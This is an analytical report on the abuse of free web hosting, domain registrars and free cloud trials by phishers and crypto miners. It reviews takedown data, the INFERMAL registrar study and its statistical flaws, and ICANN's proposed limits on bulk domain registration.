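*A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (Saha Roy, Karanjit and Nilizadeh, later published as *Phishing in the Free Waters*) measured the effect of these advantages. Between November 2022 and May 2023, the researchers' software collected new Twitter and Facebook posts that linked to sites on any of 17 free website builders. A classifier trained on pages that two students had checked by hand then identified the phishing pages. It was 97% accurate in tests.

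It found 31,405 such phishing pages. The researchers reported each page to its host and tracked how long it stayed online. For comparison, they followed an equal number of phishing sites on ordinary domains, collected from the same two social networks over the same months.

| | Pages on free builders | Ordinary phishing sites |
|---|---|---|
| Taken down | 29% | 78% |
| Median time to takedown | 9 h 43 min | 3 h 47 min |
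| Flagged by Google Safe Browsing | 18% | 74% |
| Median time to flag | 6 h 1 min | 51 min |

The median times cover only the pages that hosts removed or Google flagged, so they understate the difference. By the end of the tracking period, most of the ordinary sites were gone, while most of the free pages were still online. The results for individual builders average 34% taken down, not 29%, and the paper gives the tracking period as one week in one place and two in another, but neither inconsistency comes close to explaining the gap. The sample leaves out phishing that arrived by email or text message.

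Removal rates varied widely among the free hosts. Wix removed 65% of the pages reported to it, and Weebly and 000webhost each removed 59%, usually within about two hours. Google removed 9% on Blogspot and 8% on Google Sites, and WordPress removed 5%. The three fastest hosts also replied to most of the researchers' reports, while WordPress replied to none. Some pages on Google's services were harder to recognise because they had no password form, only a link to a phishing site elsewhere.

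Quick removal didn't reliably drive phishers away. Interisle counted 19,035 attacks at Weebly in the year to April 2023 and 29,934 two years later. Attacks at Hostinger, which owns 000webhost, fell by 45% in a year. A phisher can profit from a free page even if it lasts only two hours.

### The fall at Blogspot and the growth elsewhere

Interisle counts each phishing site on a free host separately in its attack totals but not in its domain totals. The 2025 figures come from Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025), and the 2026 figures come from the Cybercrime Information Center.

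| Year to April | All phishing attacks | At subdomain providers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,850,392 | 302,086 | 16% |
| 2024 | 1,897,952 | 454,948 | 24% |
| 2025 | 1,963,390 | 256,026 | 13% |
| 2026 | 4,251,720 | 432,990 | 10% |

Google's services, mostly Blogspot, accounted for both the peak and the fall. Phishing attacks hosted on them rose from 77,580 in the year to April 2023 to 247,582 the next year, then dropped to 30,703. A single campaign made up about a quarter of the rise. From December 2023 to April 2024, phishers imitating the Russian gas company Gazprom used at least 44,461 Blogspot addresses. These contained only 6,715 different blog names, apparently because the same blog could appear under many of Blogspot's country endings. At least some of the blogs only sent visitors on to phishing sites on domains the phishers had bought. Interisle identified 311 of those domains,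 so the free pages added far more to the attack count than the bought domains did.

The end of that campaign might explain about a fifth of the later fall, but the rest is unexplained. Domain Name Wire's *Report names commonly used TLDs for phishing attacks* (2025) credits Google with reducing abuse, but Interisle says only that reports of phishing on Google's services fell. Google may have improved its checks or removals, which would be a big change from its record in 2023. Phishers may have left for other reasons, or Interisle's sources may have changed what they reported.

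Attacks at Duck DNS also fell, by 84%, but attacks at all other subdomain providers combined rose by 59%, from about 136,000 to 216,000. Webflow, a website builder, went from 3,067 attacks to 33,418, and Cloudflare's count more than doubled to 43,857. GitBook, which hosts software documentation, began offering subdomains in 2024 and had 21,981 attacks in the year to April 2025. Phishers may have moved to these hosts from Blogspot, but the growing hosts in Interisle's top ten gained only about 40% as many attacks as Google and Duck DNS lost, so most of those attacks didn't reappear at other free hosts that year. Attacks on domains that phishers had bought rose by 312,000 in the same period, more than enough to make up the difference.

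Free hosting grew again in the year to April 2026, by between 69% and 114%. The range reflects different starting figures for 2025, with the Cybercrime Information Center's comparison using a lower one than Interisle's report. Strutt and Piscitello attribute the growth to much heavier use of providers other than Google. Cybercrime Information Center's *Cybercrime Supply Chain Studies* (2026), which also covers spam and malware, counts over 1.1 million abused subdomains, up 67% in a year and close to the nearly 1.2 million in the 2024 edition.

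Some of the 2026 growth may come from better data collection. Interisle received 7.3 million phishing reports, up from 3.9 million. APWG (2026), an industry group that keeps its own count, recorded 3.8 million attacks in 2025, hardly more than the 3.76 million in 2024.

The share of phishing attacks that use free hosts is less sensitive to this problem, and it has been falling. It was 10% in the year to April 2026 and 7% in the Cybercrime Information Center's figures for May to July. But blocklists miss phishing pages on free hosts more often than ordinary phishing sites. Saha Roy and colleagues tested three of the four sources that Interisle uses and found them 1.5 to 4 times as likely to list an ordinary phishing site as one on a free host. If the same bias applied in the year to April 2026, free hosts' true share that year was between 14% and 33%.

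### AI site builders

Some web hosts now offer AI tools that build a site from a description, such as Vercel's v0. Strutt and Piscitello warn that phishers can use such tools to produce near-identical copies of a company's pages, including working login forms. Vercel also lets users publish these sites with a free account, so a phisher can get the page, its web address and its hosting from one company.

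Attacks hosted at Vercel rose from 5,663 in the year to April 2024 to 21,442 a year later. It's unclear how many involved v0, because Interisle records where a page is hosted, not how it was made. Attacks hosted at Webflow grew much faster, nearly elevenfold, and Interisle describes Webflow's appeal as free hosting and a no-code builder. Phishers could already make a convincing page in minutes with a drag-and-drop builder or a kit, so an AI tool may not have saved them much work.

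Interisle blames part of Vercel's problem on how it assigns names. Vercel automatically gives each new project a subdomain based on the name the customer chooses, and phishers used this to obtain hundreds of names that imitated PancakeSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange. Vercel could catch many of these by comparing new project names with a list of commonly imitated brands, whether or not the customer used AI to build the page.

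A company that writes the page as well as hosting it can also intervene before the page exists. It can refuse to copy a bank's login page for someone with no connection to the bank. But the phisher could make the page with another tool and upload it to the same host, so the host would still need to check what customers publish.

### What hosts can limit instead of charging

Free hosting has many legitimate users. Programmers use it to publish documentation and show clients unfinished work, and a café or a sports club can put up a page without learning to code. Even a small fee would exclude people without a payment card and deter many who only want to try something out. It probably wouldn't deter many phishers, since they seem to have readily paid for domain names after Freenom closed. Interisle argues that some hosts have accepted abuse as a side effect of attracting as many users as possible.

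Hosts could stay free but restrict what new accounts can do. Forms are an obvious feature to restrict, because about 86% of the phishing pages that Saha Roy and colleagues found had fields for passwords or other personal details. A host could block such fields until an account had some history or its owner had passed a check. This would hardly affect a café that only wants to display its menu, but it would inconvenience a club that takes membership applications.

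Phishers could respond to limits on forms by using free pages only to send visitors elsewhere, as the Gazprom campaign did. In the 2022–23 data, 24% of the phishing pages on Google Sites already did this. Limits on forms would therefore work better alongside limits on outbound links and on embedding other sites, at least while an account is new. Limiting links would seriously restrict bloggers, who often link to other sites.

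Making new pages expire would help only if they expired very quickly. The average phishing attack lasts less than a day, so a page that expired after a week would still serve most phishers. A limit of a few hours might suit a programmer showing a draft to a client, but it would make free hosting useless for a café or a club.

Interisle recommends limiting how many free accounts one customer can open and blocking automated sign-ups. With a limit of five blogs per account, the Gazprom phishers would have needed more than 1,300 accounts for their 6,715 blog names. That would hinder them only if each account took some effort or money to open, but Interisle found in 2024 that some subdomain providers didn't confirm new customers' email addresses.

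## Which registrar features attract phishers

Phishers who pay for domain names buy most of them from a few sellers. In the INFERMAL study, which ICANN funded, the registrar NameSilo sold 40% of the malicious domains, and four registrars together sold 77%. The .cn, .dk and Freenom cases each follow one seller through a change of policy, while INFERMAL compares dozens of registrars over the same six months. Nosyk and colleagues recorded 73 features of the registrars and the domain endings they sell, from prices and payment methods to checks on new customers, and estimated which features were associated with more phishing.

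### The malicious and legitimate samples

The researchers started with about 28,000 malicious domains sold by 157 registrars and reported by three blocklists between August 2023 and January 2024. They took most of their price and service data from TLD-List, a price-comparison site that covers 75 registrars, so they could use only domains sold by registrars on that site. That left 14,474 domains from 31 registrars, under 165 domain endings.

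This step removed Gname and NICENIC, two of the four largest sellers of malicious domains, and both have since become more prominent. Interisle found that Gname sold 881,225 malicious domains in bulk during 2025, more than any other registrar, and that most of NICENIC's new domains that year were malicious. INFERMAL therefore can't show what attracts phishers to some of the most heavily abused registrars.

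For comparison, the researchers drew about 15,400 legitimate domains from 19 million created in the same months that appeared on neither of two large blocklists. They sampled each registrar in proportion to its share of all existing generic names. A registrar that has grown quickly through discounts has a larger share of new sales than of existing names, so the sample probably includes too few of its legitimate customers. That could exaggerate how strongly discounts attract phishers compared with other customers.

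### Testing the registrars' checks

Few registrars publish how they screen customers, so the researchers opened accounts to test the screening. They entered an email address without an "@", a phone number with too many digits and a postal code with too few. All the registrars rejected the email address. Twenty-three checked the format of the phone number, but only seven rejected the postal code.

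The researchers also gave their real contact details to see which registrars would verify them before a purchase. Of the 31 registrars, 26 sent a confirmation email, but only six checked that the phone number worked. ICANN gives registrars up to 15 days after the sale to do this check, and a typical phishing attack ends well before then.

Next they tried to put three suspicious names in the shopping cart: office365-my-account, facebook-login-page and a string of 20 random characters. Two registrars refused the names containing brands, but one of them let an older account add them, which suggests that it trusts established customers more. A third registrar accepted the Facebook name and suggested using it for "a secure and official login page for Facebook users". No registrar objected to the random string, although random names are common in bulk purchases by criminals.

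The researchers stopped before paying, so they could not see any checks that a registrar runs on the payment or on the order afterwards.

### The first model

The first model counts malicious domains for each pair of registrar and domain ending. For example, NameSilo's .top names include 1,807 malicious domains, and Alibaba Cloud's include 148. The top 20 of the 1,066 pairs account for 57% of the malicious domains. The researchers used negative binomial regression, which suits counts this uneven. It estimates how the count differs when one feature differs and the others in the model stay the same.

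The model's coefficient for each feature has to be converted into a percentage. For discounts, the coefficient is 0.3979 per dollar. Raising e (about 2.718) to that power gives 1.49, so each extra dollar of discount goes with 49% more malicious domains. A pair with 100 malicious domains and no discount would be expected to have 149 with a one-dollar discount and 222 with a two-dollar discount, because the second 49% increase applies to the 149.

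The table gives the published percentages. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, converted from the published coefficients in the same way.

| Feature | Difference in malicious domains | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| API for registering names or opening accounts | +401% | +296% to +530% |
| Free DNS service (which connects a name to its server) | +205% | +34% to +594% |
| Free web hosting | +88% | +32% to +169% |
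| Discount, per dollar | +49% | +38% to +61% |
| Cryptocurrency accepted | +30% | +5% to +61% |
| Lower price, per dollar | +6.6% | +6% to +8% |
| Restrictions on who can register | −63% | −76% to −44% |
| Email or phone confirmed before purchase | −70% | −76% to −63% |
| Bank transfer accepted | −74% | −80% to −66% |
| Free security certificate | −81% | −87% to −72% |

Blocking or warning about suspicious names had no clear association with phishing, perhaps because so few registrars did it.

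### Why 49% is the wrong figure for price

The study's abstract wrongly attributes the 49% to "each dollar reduction in registration fees". In the model, the 49% applies only to discounts, and the figure for the ordinary price is 6.6%. Internet Society's *Exposing the Roots of Phishing DNS Abuse*, a summary by Nosyk, distinguishes the two. Interisle repeated the error twice in the report it sent to ICANN's board in June 2026. At an ICANN meeting that month, Lu's presentation *Summarizing DNS & Security Academic Conference Papers in 2025* (2026) also gave the 49% as the effect of a one-dollar lower price.

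The mistake could lead anyone using price as a barrier to overestimate its effect. If a registrar raises its ordinary price by $5, the 49% figure suggests that malicious registrations would fall by 86%. The coefficient for price suggests a fall of about 29%, and even that assumes the association is causal.

A dollar off in a promotion matters much more than a dollar off the ordinary price, even though the buyer saves the same amount. Part of the reason may be that prices ranged from $0.78 to $69. Phishers would hardly notice a cut from $60 to $59, but such differences count towards the average effect of a dollar. Discounts may also be a sign that a registrar is chasing volume. Interisle describes registries that pay rebates to registrars for meeting sales targets, which gives a registrar a reason to welcome anyone who buys in bulk. If so, ending the discount while the registrar still chases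 volume might reduce abuse by much less than the coefficient implies.

### The second model

Cheap domains and free services attract legitimate customers as well as phishers, so a feature can raise the number of malicious domains by attracting more customers of every kind. To account for this, the second model compares 29,890 individual domains, about half of them malicious. It is a multilevel logistic regression, which estimates the odds that a given domain is malicious. "Multilevel" means that each registrar and each domain ending has its own baseline, which makes the model less likely to mistake the effect of something else about a registrar for an effect of its features.

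Only discounts and restrictions now separate malicious domains from legitimate ones. Nosyk and colleagues report that each dollar of discount raises the odds of a domain being malicious by about 1.3%, so a $10 discount raises them by 13.8%. Restrictions lower the odds by about 19%, which would reduce the malicious share of an evenly split sample from 50% to 45%.

API access, cryptocurrency payment, free hosting and email or phone checks are no longer clearly associated with malicious registrations. Neither is the ordinary price, though the malicious domains cost $4.71 on average and the legitimate ones $8.62. Much of that gap may come from differences between cheap and expensive domain endings, which the model partly accounts for by giving each ending its own baseline. Of the price results, only the one for discounts holds up in both models, although ICANN calls price sensitivity the study's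 most consistent finding.

The second model's effects may be larger than they look. The published table gives a leftover variance of 0.13, but a standard logistic model fixes that variance at about 3.3. The model may therefore be linear, with coefficients that are changes in probability instead of changes in odds. If so, restrictions would lower the chance that a domain is malicious by 21 percentage points, from 50% to 29%, close to the effect in the first model. The effect of API access would still be unclear, ranging from 8 points lower to 32 points higher, and the effect of discounts would still be small, at about one point per dollar.

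Nosyk's Internet Society summary of the version of the study published at a computer security conference in 2025 says that attackers disproportionately favour free web hosting, but the second model in the original report showed no clear difference. The evidence on free hosting is limited in either case, because only 254 of the 14,474 malicious domains came with an offer of it.

### Free certificates and other odd results

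According to the first model, a registrar that gives away security certificates has 81% fewer malicious domains. It's hard to see why, since most phishing sites use a certificate and their owners can get one free elsewhere. A phisher worried about the public certificate logs could decline the offer.

More likely, registrars that offer free certificates differ from the rest in ways the model leaves out. Only 235 malicious domains came with this offer, so a few registrars could produce the whole result. The registrars that offer free certificates may also be largely the same ones that offer free hosting. If so, the effects of the two features would be hard to separate, and the +88% for hosting and −81% for certificates should be read together. Combined, they predict about 65% fewer malicious domains for a registrar with both features than for one with neither.

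The result for bank transfers has a similar problem. The researchers suggest that transfers deter phishers because they are traceable and involve extra checks. But registrars that accept transfers usually accept other payment methods too. Credit cards were available for 99.7% of the malicious domains and PayPal for 98.9%, so almost no phisher would have had to use a transfer. Accepting transfers may instead be typical of registrars with more business customers.

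In the first model, a registrar whose bulk search tool checks 5,000 names at once would be expected to have about 78% fewer malicious domains than one whose tool checks 20. The researchers had expected phishers to like such tools, because criminals often buy names in batches. ICANN lists bulk registration among the features strongly associated with abuse, although bulk search was the only bulk feature in the model and it was associated with fewer malicious domains.

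Better evidence that criminals buy in bulk comes from Interisle, which estimates that 88% of the malicious generic domain names registered in 2025 were part of a batch, meaning at least ten blocklisted names bought from one registrar, each within ten minutes of the last. The largest batch was 10,848 .bond names, which the registrar GMO sold in just over five hours. The buyer must have used software to place that many orders, though not necessarily an API.

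These odd results are a reason for caution about the rest of the table. Registrars that offered a free certificate had about a fifth as many malicious domains, though a free certificate is very unlikely to repel phishers. Registrars with API access had about five times as many. If unmeasured differences between registrars can explain the certificate result, they could also explain the API result.

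### What the API figure measures

The 401% result is the most relevant to AI agents, which can use an API more easily than a web page, but it is also one of the figures most likely to mislead readers.

The first model does not account for registrar size. A large registrar sells more names of every kind and may also be more likely to offer an API, so some of the abuse associated with API access could be due to size. GoDaddy, the largest registrar, had an open API throughout the study. The second model largely removes the effect of size by comparing malicious names with legitimate ones, and its results no longer show a clear association between API access and abuse.

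The 1,066 pairs also come from only a few dozen registrars, and a registrar usually offers the same API for every ending it sells. The first model treats every pair as separate evidence, which probably makes the ranges in the table too narrow.

The researchers recorded which features each registrar offered, but not which ones the buyer of each name used. Sixteen of the 31 registrars had a free API, 12 let software register names and four let software open accounts. ICANN says that attackers used open APIs to create multiple accounts and claim discounts meant for new customers, but acknowledges in the same document that it isn't always possible to confirm whether a buyer used an API. Nosyk and colleagues say only that attackers may do this. The data don't show whether they did, but it's plausible because 4,423 of the malicious names were available at a discount limited to one name.

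The model records cryptocurrency acceptance as a yes-or-no feature, so Porkbun gets the same value as a registrar that accepts cryptocurrency without checking identity. Porkbun warned buyers who paid with cryptocurrency that it might verify their identity, and it sold only 167 of the malicious domains.

After the study period, GoDaddy restricted parts of its API to customers with a minimum number of domains or a paid subscription. Comparing malicious registrations there before and after the change, and at other registrars over the same months, could give better evidence about the effect of API access than the 401% figure does.

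### Restrictions and identity checks

The researchers merged many of their features before running the models, and "Restrictions" combines 14 of them. One is an ID requirement, but others limit a domain ending to residents of a region, members of a profession or people over a certain age, and some concern what a site can contain. The 63% is therefore an average over very different rules and doesn't measure the effect of an ID check alone.

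ICANN attributes the same result to identity verification, registration delays and checks on business customers. This greatly overstates the result's support for identity checks, because delays and business checks are not among the 14 features.

The study also combined email and phone checks, which together have a slightly stronger association with low abuse than restrictions do. This is surprising because a phisher can easily get a disposable email address. Most registrars already confirmed email addresses, so the result depends heavily on the few that did not and the six that checked phone numbers. The association also disappears in the second model, so it is weak evidence that a confirmation email prevents 70% of abuse.

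ICANN published clarifications in June 2025 to address misreadings of the study (Tajalizadehkhoob, 2025, *ICANN Publishes Insights and Clarifications on INFERMAL Study*). It warned that the percentages are correlations and don't show that any feature causes abuse by itself. A month earlier, Nosyk and colleagues had explained in a presentation that adding or removing other features would change the 401%. But ICANN doesn't consistently heed its own warning in the clarifications. It states in a heading that proactive measures reduce abuse, and it recommends limiting API access to vetted customers. That restriction may well be sensible, and ICANN has since proposed limits on bulk registration by new customers, but INFERMAL is not strong evidence of how much such a rule would reduce abuse.

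### Whether checks deter legitimate buyers

According to ICANN, restrictions "did not appear to deter legitimate registrants". In a summary for the Internet Society, Nosyk makes the same claim but adds that registrars should weigh the risk of losing legitimate customers. The original report is more cautious and says that strict rules may put off people who want to register quickly and easily.

Neither model can settle this. The second model shows that malicious domains make up a smaller share where restrictions apply, but it doesn't count the people who gave up. Suppose a registrar has 100 malicious and 900 legitimate buyers, then introduces an ID check. The odds of a buyer being malicious would fall by 19% if 19 phishers left and every legitimate customer stayed, but also if 46 phishers and 300 legitimate customers left. The model can't distinguish the first outcome, which is a success,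 from the second, in which the registrar loses a third of its legitimate customers.

A registrar could estimate how many legitimate customers a check deters by recording how many people abandon their orders at each step, before and after it introduces the check. It would also need to follow up with some of those who left, because phishers abandon orders too.

### Takedown speed

Registrars that suspend phishing domains quickly might attract fewer phishers. Nosyk and colleagues tested whether complaints speed up suspension by reporting 768 phishing domains to 22 of the 31 registrars. The reported domains stayed online for an average of 70 minutes after blocklisting, compared with 61 minutes for unreported domains. The complaints made no visible difference, probably because registrars were already following the blocklists or receiving reports from other people.

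The median time to take down a reported domain ranged from within a few minutes at three of the registrars that received complaints to almost four and a half hours at the slowest. But takedown speed had almost no relation to where phishers bought their domains. In the first model, slower registrars had very slightly fewer malicious domains, and the second model showed no clear difference.

Fast takedowns may not seem to deter phishers because a cheap domain can earn back its price within an hour. Reverse causation could also hide a deterrent effect, since registrars may build fast takedown teams partly because they have a serious phishing problem.

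A larger problem is that the study counts a domain as malicious only if it was suspended within a month. A registrar that suspended one phishing domain in ten within an hour and ignored the rest would look as fast as one that suspended all ten within an hour. The nine ignored domains would also not be counted as malicious, so the registrar would appear to have less abuse than it did.

Some registrars usually leave phishers' domains alone. Interisle found that only 16% of 19,419 blocklisted .pink domains had been removed from the .pink zone file by September 2025. The figure for .gift was 9%. Registrars had suspended 34 of a group of 442 .pink names imitating the messaging service Telegram after several months. INFERMAL suggests that phishers care little whether a name lasts one hour or four, but it can't show whether they prefer registrars that usually leave their names alone.

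## ICANN's proposed limits on bulk registration by new customers

ICANN is considering a rule that would stop new or untrusted customers from registering domain names "at scale" until they had shown basic trustworthiness. It would apply to all ICANN-accredited registrars and their resellers, but only for generic top-level domains such as .com. Nobody has yet decided how many names count as "at scale" or how a customer would earn trust. The rule can't set a minimum price, because ICANN treats pricing as outside its remit.

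### Two policy processes

The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) develops ICANN's policy for generic domain endings. In August 2025 its council asked ICANN's staff to examine gaps in the rules on abuse. ICANN's *Final Issue Report on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025), published that December, recommended two policy processes, one to make registrars check an abuser's other domains and one to limit new customers' access to registration APIs. The staff's case for API limits relied heavily on INFERMAL's shaky 401% figure.

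On 11 December 2025, the council voted to start both processes, but only the group working on associated domains began at once. Work on bulk registration was to wait until the council judged the time right. Murphy (2026), in *ICANN rules could hamper agentic AI domain regs*, reported in July that the bulk registration process had a first draft of a charter, which sets a working group's task, but no working group. Murphy thought ICANN could approve a policy at the end of 2027 at the earliest, and that the rules would take effect perhaps a year later.

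Even 2028 may be optimistic, because ICANN's Board must approve any policy and has no deadline to do so. Domain Brief's German newsletter article *Alle GNSO-Gruppen verlangen verbindliche Fristen, das Board lehnt ab* reports that six industry and user groups that rarely agree asked the Board to decide within six months. The Board refused in August 2026, when one set of recommendations had been waiting since December 2024. However, the group on associated domains published its draft that same month, earlier than the February 2027 date expected by NCSG (2026), which represents non-commercial users.

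### Interisle's evidence for a binding rule

In June 2026, Interisle sent ICANN's Board statistics supporting a binding rule. Of the 85 million generic domain names created in 2025, 8.5 million had appeared on blocklists by 18 May 2026. Five registrars (Dynadot, Gname, Namecheap, NameSilo and GoDaddy) sold half of the blocklisted names.

The 10% is a count, but Interisle's upper figure of 20% is a projection. Interisle first allowed for names that criminals leave idle before using them. In the second half of 2025, blocklists had added 2.32 million names created in 2024, so Interisle assumed that another 2% of the 2025 names would follow by the end of 2026, for a total of 10.1 million. It then allowed for names that blocklists miss altogether. An ICANN study of batch purchases had found about two unlisted names for every three listed ones, which gives:

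10.1 million × 5/3 = 16.8 million

These two steps may count some names twice, since blocklists may later add some of the unlisted names in a batch. Applying the ICANN ratio to the 8.5 million alone gives 14.2 million, or 17%. The ratio is also uncertain. When Interisle searched .loan, .pink and .gift itself, it found between 38% and 63% more names than the blocklists had, compared with the 67% it used in the projection. But ICANN's researchers left out batches of more than 1,000 names, so their ratio could be too low.

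Critics also dispute the 10% figure. CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn't, About DNS Abuse* argues that broad blocklists measure a domain's reputation, not the abuse a registrar must act on. ICANN's contracts cover phishing, malware, botnets and pharming (secretly redirecting visitors to fake sites), and spam only when it delivers one of those. Interisle's researchers replied in CircleID's *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse* that blocklist data are reliable and that policymakers should pursue prevention as well as takedown.

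Interisle gives the example of a single buyer who registered at least 350,000 .bond names in 2025, apparently for an advertising network that unrelated criminals then used to spread malware. Many of these names probably count towards the 8.5 million, but a registrar might struggle to prove that their owner had committed abuse. The 10% is therefore a better measure of how many new names security firms distrust than of how many a registrar could lawfully suspend.

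Interisle argues for a binding rule because registrars have an incentive to sell to criminals, who constantly need new names and so are steady customers for a registrar that sells large volumes at low margins. In the last two months of 2025, GMO sold more than a million .bond names for about $0.75 each, almost all of them apparently generated by software. A registrar that turned away such buyers would risk losing the sales to a competitor, but a binding rule would apply to both. Phishers could still use country-code domains, free hosting and hacked sites.

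FUNNULL's purchases show how little registrars' existing checks can achieve. On 29 May 2025 US sanctions barred Americans from doing business with this criminal hosting network. Interisle found that FUNNULL registered thousands more .loan names after the sanctions, including large batches at American registrars. Most of its existing .loan names stayed online. Interisle linked many of these purchases to FUNNULL through naming patterns and shared servers rather than customer records, but the long numerical sequences in the names make a coincidence unlikely.

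### Activity or identity

ICANN's issue report and the public comments on it contain several possible conditions for bulk access:

- The customer has already held at least one name, without any action for abuse, through the period in which a registrar can cancel a new name for a refund (normally five days).
- The customer's account has reached a minimum age.
- The customer has a clean transaction history. Some registrars already withhold API access until a customer has made more than three purchases without a fraud or abuse flag.
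- The registrar has done basic vetting and verified the customer's payment method, as the .au registry suggested.
- The registrar has not confirmed that the customer registered any domain for abuse. An existing customer who failed this test would lose bulk access.

Most of these are based on the customer's activity, as the NetBeacon Institute favours. In a May 2025 white paper, it argued that activity is a more reliable test than identity and easier to apply. A registrar already knows how old an account is and how many complaints it has received, so it doesn't need to collect passports or judge whether they are genuine. A criminal with stolen papers would still have to build up a clean record. The heavy abuse of .cn, where buyers must prove their identity, supports this argument. Tucows, a large registrar, told ICANN that a customer's identity "has not been shown to be a factor in identifying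 DNS Abuse".

An activity test may cost very little to pass, so the limit on how many names an account can buy after passing matters at least as much as the test. Suppose a criminal must buy a $2 name and leave it unused for five days. If the account can then buy 10,000 names before the registrar confirms any abuse, the test adds a fiftieth of a cent to the cost of each. If the account can buy only 50, the test adds four cents a name, and the criminal needs another account and another five days for the next 50.

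Activity records also depend on registrars noticing abuse, and an account can keep a clean record if its registrar ignores complaints. Of the 76,892 .loan names that Interisle found on blocklists, only about 7% had left the registry's published file before their first anniversary. ICANN's staff also warn that criminals use several accounts and buy names in small batches over time.

Identity checks could make it harder for an excluded customer to return. A registrar that closes FUNNULL's account can't easily tell when FUNNULL opens another under an invented name, and it can't apply sanctions to a buyer it hasn't identified. Denmark's closure of scam shops is the best evidence that identity checks can work when a registry does them well. ICANN's Business Constituency, which represents commercial internet users, pointed out that since April 2024 GoDaddy has required bidders in its domain auctions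 to submit a government ID, a photograph and proof of address. Large registrars can evidently run such checks, though a bidder for a valuable name may accept more scrutiny than someone buying a domain for a few dollars.

Under the most specific identity proposals, a bulk buyer's activity would determine whether they have to prove their identity. India's government suggested KYC checks once a customer passes a threshold, such as several abuse reports within 30 days. ICANN's Intellectual Property Constituency suggested demanding an ID after a credible complaint. This approach would spare most buyers, but the checks would come too late to prevent the abuse that led to them. Interisle's June study calls for "contractually binding and enforceable policies" without choosing between activity and identity. ICANN's December draft charter favours activity, but its phrase "not just identity" leaves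 room for both.

Either approach would burden some honest newcomers. A new company has no history, and NCSG asked ICANN to make sure small organisations and people outside rich countries could still earn trust. A company that needs 500 names today might rather show its registration papers than wait a month, while an activist who needs five names may have good reason not to identify herself.

### How much discretion registrars should have

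Registrars broadly accept some limits but want to choose their own. Namecheap warned that publishing exact thresholds would show criminals how to stay just below them. Wholesale registrars take nearly all their orders through APIs from resellers, so a blanket restriction on APIs would interrupt ordinary business. ICANN's staff suggest treating companies with a signed reseller agreement differently from retail customers.

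Letting each registrar define trust for itself would be most dangerous at registrars that profit from bulk buyers or don't care who the buyers are, because they could set a test that everyone passes. As a compromise, registrars could keep their thresholds secret from the public but not from ICANN. The draft rules on associated domains already take this approach by requiring each registrar to write down its procedure and show it to ICANN on request.

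### Checking an abuser's other domains

ICANN's contracts require a registrar to act when it has good evidence that a domain is being used for abuse, but they don't require it to check the customer's other domains. A phisher with 100 domains may therefore lose only the one that someone reports.

GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026) makes eight draft recommendations to change this. Once a registrar had evidence that a customer had registered a name for abuse, it would have to look for associated names and check whether those were abusive too. It could link names through a shared account, common servers or similar wording. A hacked site would not trigger the check, and registrars would not have to collect new data. They would have to act "promptly", with no fixed deadline, and keep enough records to prove they had done the check.

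Interisle's .pink data suggest how useful this could be. Blocklists had caught only 77 of the 442 names that imitated Telegram, but all 442 followed the same pattern and came from the same registrar. In OSIR's *ICANN* (2026), ICANN's researchers found that 56.4% of the malicious names reported in one week of September 2025 had at least one associated name. They used only public data, so registrars could probably find more associated names by comparing accounts and payment details.

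A registrar would have to check only the names it had sold. On a single day in September 2024, FUNNULL spread the sequence from 00044.pink to 00099.pink across three registrars, so each could have found only its own share. Domain Brief's *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen* reports that ICANN's government advisers have suggested that registrars exchange information. The advisers also want the associated-domain rules in force before ICANN's next round of new domain endings goes live, and contact details verified before a new name works.

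ICANN Business Constituency (2026) called for firmer duties than the draft contains, with mandatory action within a set time. CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks* reports that other commenters worry about innocent owners and want safeguards against acting on weak links. Two customers of the same reseller, for example, may share servers without knowing each other. The draft tells registrars not to assume that shared attributes mean a shared owner.

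These checks would also make activity-based limits more effective. If a registrar used one complaint to find the rest of a criminal's names, it could withdraw bulk access from all the accounts involved. The limits would also reduce the number of names the registrar had to find.

### Why the draft no longer names APIs

ICANN's original proposal concerned APIs, but Meta and an industry anti-abuse group objected that APIs were only one tool for buying domains in bulk. The 2026 draft charter uses "technology neutral" language instead. Murphy says APIs may matter less in future and believes the drafters had AI agents in mind, though the charter doesn't mention them. An agent could easily avoid a limit on API access alone by filling in a registrar's ordinary order form.

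The broader wording creates a new difficulty because a rule against buying "at scale" needs some definition of how many names make a bulk purchase, even if each registrar sets its own number. ICANN's staff had seen avoiding that definition as an advantage of limiting API access.

Murphy warns that the rule could limit what agents can do. It would hardly affect an agent that registers one name for a bakery. It could be a bigger problem for a company whose agents buy names for thousands of principals. Such companies may become common now that agents can buy domains through the payment company Stripe. If the company used one account, a single phisher among its principals could end bulk access for all the others. Separate accounts would avoid this, but each would start with no history. A reseller agreement might suit the company better, since the company would then share responsibility for screening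 its principals.

OSIR, a registrar with an interest in the outcome because it sells to AI agents, points out that the signals ICANN's researchers use to link malicious names also resemble ordinary automation. The researchers look for names with the same registrar and servers, created within seconds or hours of each other. An agent that sets up 20 shops in an afternoon would fit that description. To reduce the risk of error, the researchers start from a name already reported for abuse and check whether the other names are worded similarly. But if a phisher and a bakery used the same agent service in the same hour, timing and servers would link their names, and the registrar might need the service's customer records to tell them apart.

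## Cryptocurrency mining on free cloud trials

An abuser can make money directly from free computing power by mining cryptocurrency, without having to deceive someone first as a phisher with a free website does. Mining means running the calculations that a currency such as Monero depends on, in return for new coins. The coins mined on a rented server are usually worth far less than the rent, but during a free trial the provider pays for the hardware and electricity, so the miner keeps whatever the coins sell for.

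Miners favoured build services, also called continuous integration (CI) services. Whenever a programmer's code changes, these services copy it onto a temporary server and run it to check that it still works. Mining programs are hard to distinguish from real tests because the server has to run whatever the programmer supplies, and real tests also use a lot of computing power.

*Crypto miners are killing free CI*, by the small build service LayerCI, links the wave of abuse to coin prices. The total value of cryptocurrencies rose from $190 billion in January 2020 to $2 trillion in April 2021. The Record's *Crypto-mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms* reports that by May 2021 miners had abused at least ten services, including GitHub, GitLab and Microsoft Azure.

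### What a free account costs and earns

Morin (2022), in *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, worked out the sums for the security company Sysdig. The code host GitHub gave each free account 2,000 minutes of build time a month, worth about $15. Mining $137 of Monero, or roughly one coin, would use about $103,000 of build time. Dividing one by the other gives the miner's income per account:

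$103,000 ÷ $15 ≈ 6,900 accounts, each used for a month

$137 ÷ 6,900 ≈ 2 cents per account

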